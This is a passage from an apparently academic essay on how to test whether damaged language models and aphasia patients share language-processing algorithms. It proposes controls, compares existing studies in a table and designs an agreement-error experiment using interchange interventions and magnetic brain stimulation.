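If coarse scoring creates the match, finer scoring should weaken it, whereas a match due to a shared algorithm should survive. Researchers could mix transcripts from patients and models, remove formatting that gives away the source, and have speech-language pathologists mark detailed symptoms without being told which is which. They should also ask the raters to guess the source of each transcript. If they can guess reliably, the scoring scheme leaves out something that distinguishes people from models.

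### A flexible map

A fitted map between two systems can create a correspondence that neither system has. The usual response is to make the map stricter, but *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) shows that a map can also be too strict. It proposes using the strictest set of maps that still translate accurately between the brains of different individuals, in both directions. A model that resembles a typical brain should then map to and from individual brains about as accurately as those brains map to each other.

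A good map between two networks should predict a layer from the same layer of the other network without making different layers look alike. One study tested several maps against this standard, using vision networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Matching single units predicted even corresponding layers poorly. A flexible seven-layer network predicted corresponding layers accurately but made different layers harder to tell apart. The best map reversed the networks' nonlinear step, applied a linear transformation and then reapplied the nonlinear step. It predicted about as accurately as the flexible network and separated the layers better.

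Using the agreement between brains as a benchmark for a model doesn't solve the problem if the map is unsuitable. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. With linear maps, the best models predicted activity in most visual areas at least as well as other people's brains did, and models with quite different architectures and training did about equally well. The study also measured how closely each area's activity resembled that of every other area. This pattern was very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it.

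The corresponding control for the stroke studies is to use the same regressions to predict brain lesions from the errors of unrelated systems, such as a noisy lookup table. If the language model and the brain run the same algorithm, those errors should predict lesions less accurately than the language model's errors do.

### Abnormal states

A lesion can also cause errors by pushing later layers into states they never normally encounter. The noise in the LLaVA studies makes weights larger as well as scrambling them, whereas dead brain tissue doesn't send stronger signals. Multiplying a weight by 1 + ε raises its average squared size by a factor of 1 + σ², so the typical damaged weight becomes about 1.5 times as large at σ = 1.1 and 2.2 times as large at σ = 2.

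Seemingly trivial details of a lesion can affect the results. In their early trials, Yang and colleagues compared two ways of silencing units. One removed the weights from the computation and the other replaced them with zeros, which should have the same effect. The first method matched 26.5 percent of patients on all seven types of response, and the second matched only 6.7 percent. The two methods used different numbers of random seeds, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

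Roll and colleagues checked their method in one model by replacing weights with averages instead of zeros. Using the overall average of a weight matrix is a weak test, because that average is so close to zero that the lesion is nearly the same. Using the average of each row or column changed the text more and only partly preserved the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage.

A better control would leave the weights unchanged and replace the units' activity with zero, their average activity, or their activity on another ordinary input. The last, called resampling, keeps each unit within its normal range. The match should disappear under resampling if abnormal states cause it, and remain if the lesion matters because it removes a step that people also use. However, resampling also inserts wrong information. A model asked to name a sheep may say "chisel" if the replacement activity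 came from a chisel, so researchers would need to average over many donor inputs and separately count errors that name the donor object.

### Human traces in the training text

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so it reflects how humans process language. For example, English speakers tend to put short phrases before long ones, probably because this makes sentences easier to produce or understand. A model can learn this tendency without having the same processing difficulty. Its training text may also include descriptions of aphasia or transcripts of patients' speech.

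Researchers could test whether the matching errors come from the training text by training otherwise identical models on different text. They could remove anything about aphasia from one version, and in another swap "goat" and "chisel" everywhere except in the captions that teach the model what pictures show. If the damaged model then called a pictured sheep a "chisel", the error would reflect relations between words in the text. If it still said "goat", the error would more likely reflect how the animals look. If the model and the brain share an algorithm, errors should depend on the site and amount of damage in the same way whichever text the model was trained on, even if the wrong words change.

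Roll and colleagues provide the nearest existing evidence, comparing models before and after training to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions had far fewer symptoms, but in similar proportions (correlation 0.86). This training is only a small change, because both models in each pair had already learned from the same enormous body of text. Nobody can remove all human traces from the training data, since a model has to be trained on human language to learn it.

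### Which studies used which controls

"Partly" in the table means a study used a weaker version of the control or applied it to only some of its results. "No" means the study doesn't appear to have used it. A dash means the study didn't fit a map between the model and the brain.

| Study | Other systems or artificial errors | Matched damage | Lesion fixed before the test | Detailed scoring with human checks | Restricted map | Different replacements | Different training text |
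|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridriksson and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | – | Partly | No |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | No | No | Partly | No | – | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | – | No | No |
| Roll and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Partly |
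| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | – | No | No |

All the damaged systems were transformers or closely related models, so no study gets a "Yes" in the first column. The study with the most controls also reports some of the largest differences between models and patients. This may be because controls remove spurious matches, but the study also used smaller models and different tasks than the naming studies did.

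### A decisive experiment

Naming is a poor task for choosing between algorithms, because language models lack the stage that assembles sounds. Making a verb agree with its subject is better. People and models can both do it, the answer is a single word, and even healthy people sometimes say "The key to the cabinets are". At least two algorithms would give the right verb:

- **Early choice:** Store the number (singular or plural) of the first noun. When another noun arrives, decide whether to keep the stored number or replace it. At the verb, read the stored number.
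- **Late choice:** Store every noun with its number. At the verb, find the subject among the stored nouns and use its number.

Psychologists have proposed theories of both kinds. The table shows the percentage of verbs that would be wrong if a perturbation made one step produce either of its two possible results at random, with equal probability.

| Algorithm | Step perturbed | "The key to the cabinet" | "The key to the cabinets" |
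|---|---|---|---|
| Early choice | At the second noun | 0 | 50 |
| Early choice | At the verb | 50 | 50 |
| Late choice | At the second noun | 0 | 0 |
| Late choice | At the verb | 0 | 50 |

With early choice, a fault at the second noun sometimes replaces the number of "key" with that of "cabinet", which matters only if the numbers differ. When the verb arrives, the system holds a single number, so a fault there affects both sentences equally. With late choice, a fault at the second noun stores the wrong number for "cabinet", but the system still retrieves "key" at the verb. A fault at the verb sometimes makes the system pick the wrong noun, which again matters only if the numbers differ.

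The first and last rows have identical errors. A researcher who chose the site after seeing the results could therefore find a perfect match between systems running different algorithms. To prevent this, researchers would have to preregister the experiment, publishing their predictions and analysis, along with the sites, perturbation strength, sentences and scoring, before collecting the data. They should also fix how the models generate text, because *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that, without a repetition penalty, several intact models told stories so repetitive that the classifier labelled the stories as machine failures.

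The researchers would first run the whole analysis on networks known to use each algorithm, with each algorithm implemented in at least two architectures. They could write the weights by hand, or train networks until interchange interventions had the effects that the algorithm predicts. The analysis should match networks that run the same algorithm on different architectures (the positive control) and separate networks that run different algorithms on the same architecture (the negative control). The analyst shouldn't know which network is which. If the positive control failed, a later mismatch between a language model and people would be weak evidence that their algorithms differ, and if the negative control failed, a match would be weak evidence that they share one.

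Next, they would use interchange interventions to find out which algorithm the language model runs. At the verb, attention gives a transformer access to all the earlier words, which suits late choice, but the model could also copy the subject's number forward as it reads. After identifying the algorithm, they would perturb the model at the second noun or just before the verb, in layers chosen with a separate set of sentences.

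People would complete the same sentences while receiving brief magnetic pulses at the corresponding moments, with sham pulses for comparison. In practice, perturbations won't make a step completely random, so the prediction would be about which sentences people complete less accurately and at which pulse times. A plural noun after a singular subject misleads people more than a singular noun after a plural subject. Neither algorithm explains this asymmetry as stated, so the researchers would need to allow for it.

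Agreement between people sets the ceiling for agreement between a model and people. Höfling and colleagues estimate it both by comparing pairs of people and by comparing each person with the average of everyone else. The second method usually gives a higher figure because the average contains less noise. Comparing pairs is fairer when the model stands in for one person. The researchers should also analyse each person separately. If half the participants chose early and half late, perturbing the verb would produce average error rates of 25 and 50 percent, which fit neither algorithm.

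If people and the language model both showed the late-choice pattern and the control networks behaved as expected, that would be good evidence that both choose the subject late, though they could still search for it differently.

### What brain methods cannot yet do

The human half of this experiment may be beyond existing methods. The electrical current surgeons apply lasts a few seconds, longer than it takes to read "The key to the cabinets is", so it would disturb both steps. Damage from a stroke is permanent, so it would also disturb both. Magnetic pulses are short enough, but they affect a patch of cortex and the areas connected to it, and nobody knows which patch would contain either step. If the same neurons store the nouns and choose between them, only the timing of the pulse could separate the two steps. A pulse that had no effect might also have missed the relevant neurons.

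The effects would probably be small too. If a pulse raised errors from 5 to 15 percent, researchers would need about 140 sentences per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase in one person. Two kinds of sentence, two moments, and real or sham pulses make eight conditions, or about 1,100 sentences. A healthy volunteer might manage that over several sessions, but a patient couldn't during brain surgery. Researchers could use the control networks to estimate in advance whether human data are likely to be good enough. They would make the networks' perturbations less precise and reduce the number of trials until the analysis could no longer distinguish the two algorithms.

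Interchange interventions would test an algorithm's steps more directly, but nobody can replace the brain activity of a person reading one sentence with the activity produced by another. For now, the evidence about these steps will be much better for models than for people.

### Would these standards rule out cognitive neuroscience?

Cognitive neuroscientists could object that hardly any accepted finding in their field has passed tests like these. Nobody has compared two people using interchange interventions, yet researchers routinely assume that people process language the same way.

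The objection has some force, but cognitive neuroscientists usually don't claim that two systems take the same steps. To show that damage to a brain area impairs naming, for example, they need controls for lesion size and task difficulty, not two rival algorithms. Researchers who compare people can also usually assume a common system, because human brains develop from similar genes, have similar anatomy and learn language in similar circumstances. Even so, Caramazza listed a common system as an assumption that his method needed. A transformer trained on text shares almost none of this background, so researchers who compare one with a brain have to provide evidence for a common system.

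The seven controls require more computing time, people to rate transcripts, and existing patient records and scans, but no new brain measurements. Only the decisive experiment depends on better ways to perturb the brain, and a study can be worthwhile without it if its claim is modest enough.

Höfling and colleagues similarly distinguish using a model as a tool from treating it as a model of the brain's computations. Someone using a damaged language model to choose a therapy needs to know whether it predicts which patients will improve, not whether it names a sheep by the same steps as the patient. These standards would weaken some conclusions in cognitive neuroscience, especially those that infer mental steps from a pattern of deficits alone. But critics within the field were questioning such inferences decades before anyone damaged a large language model.
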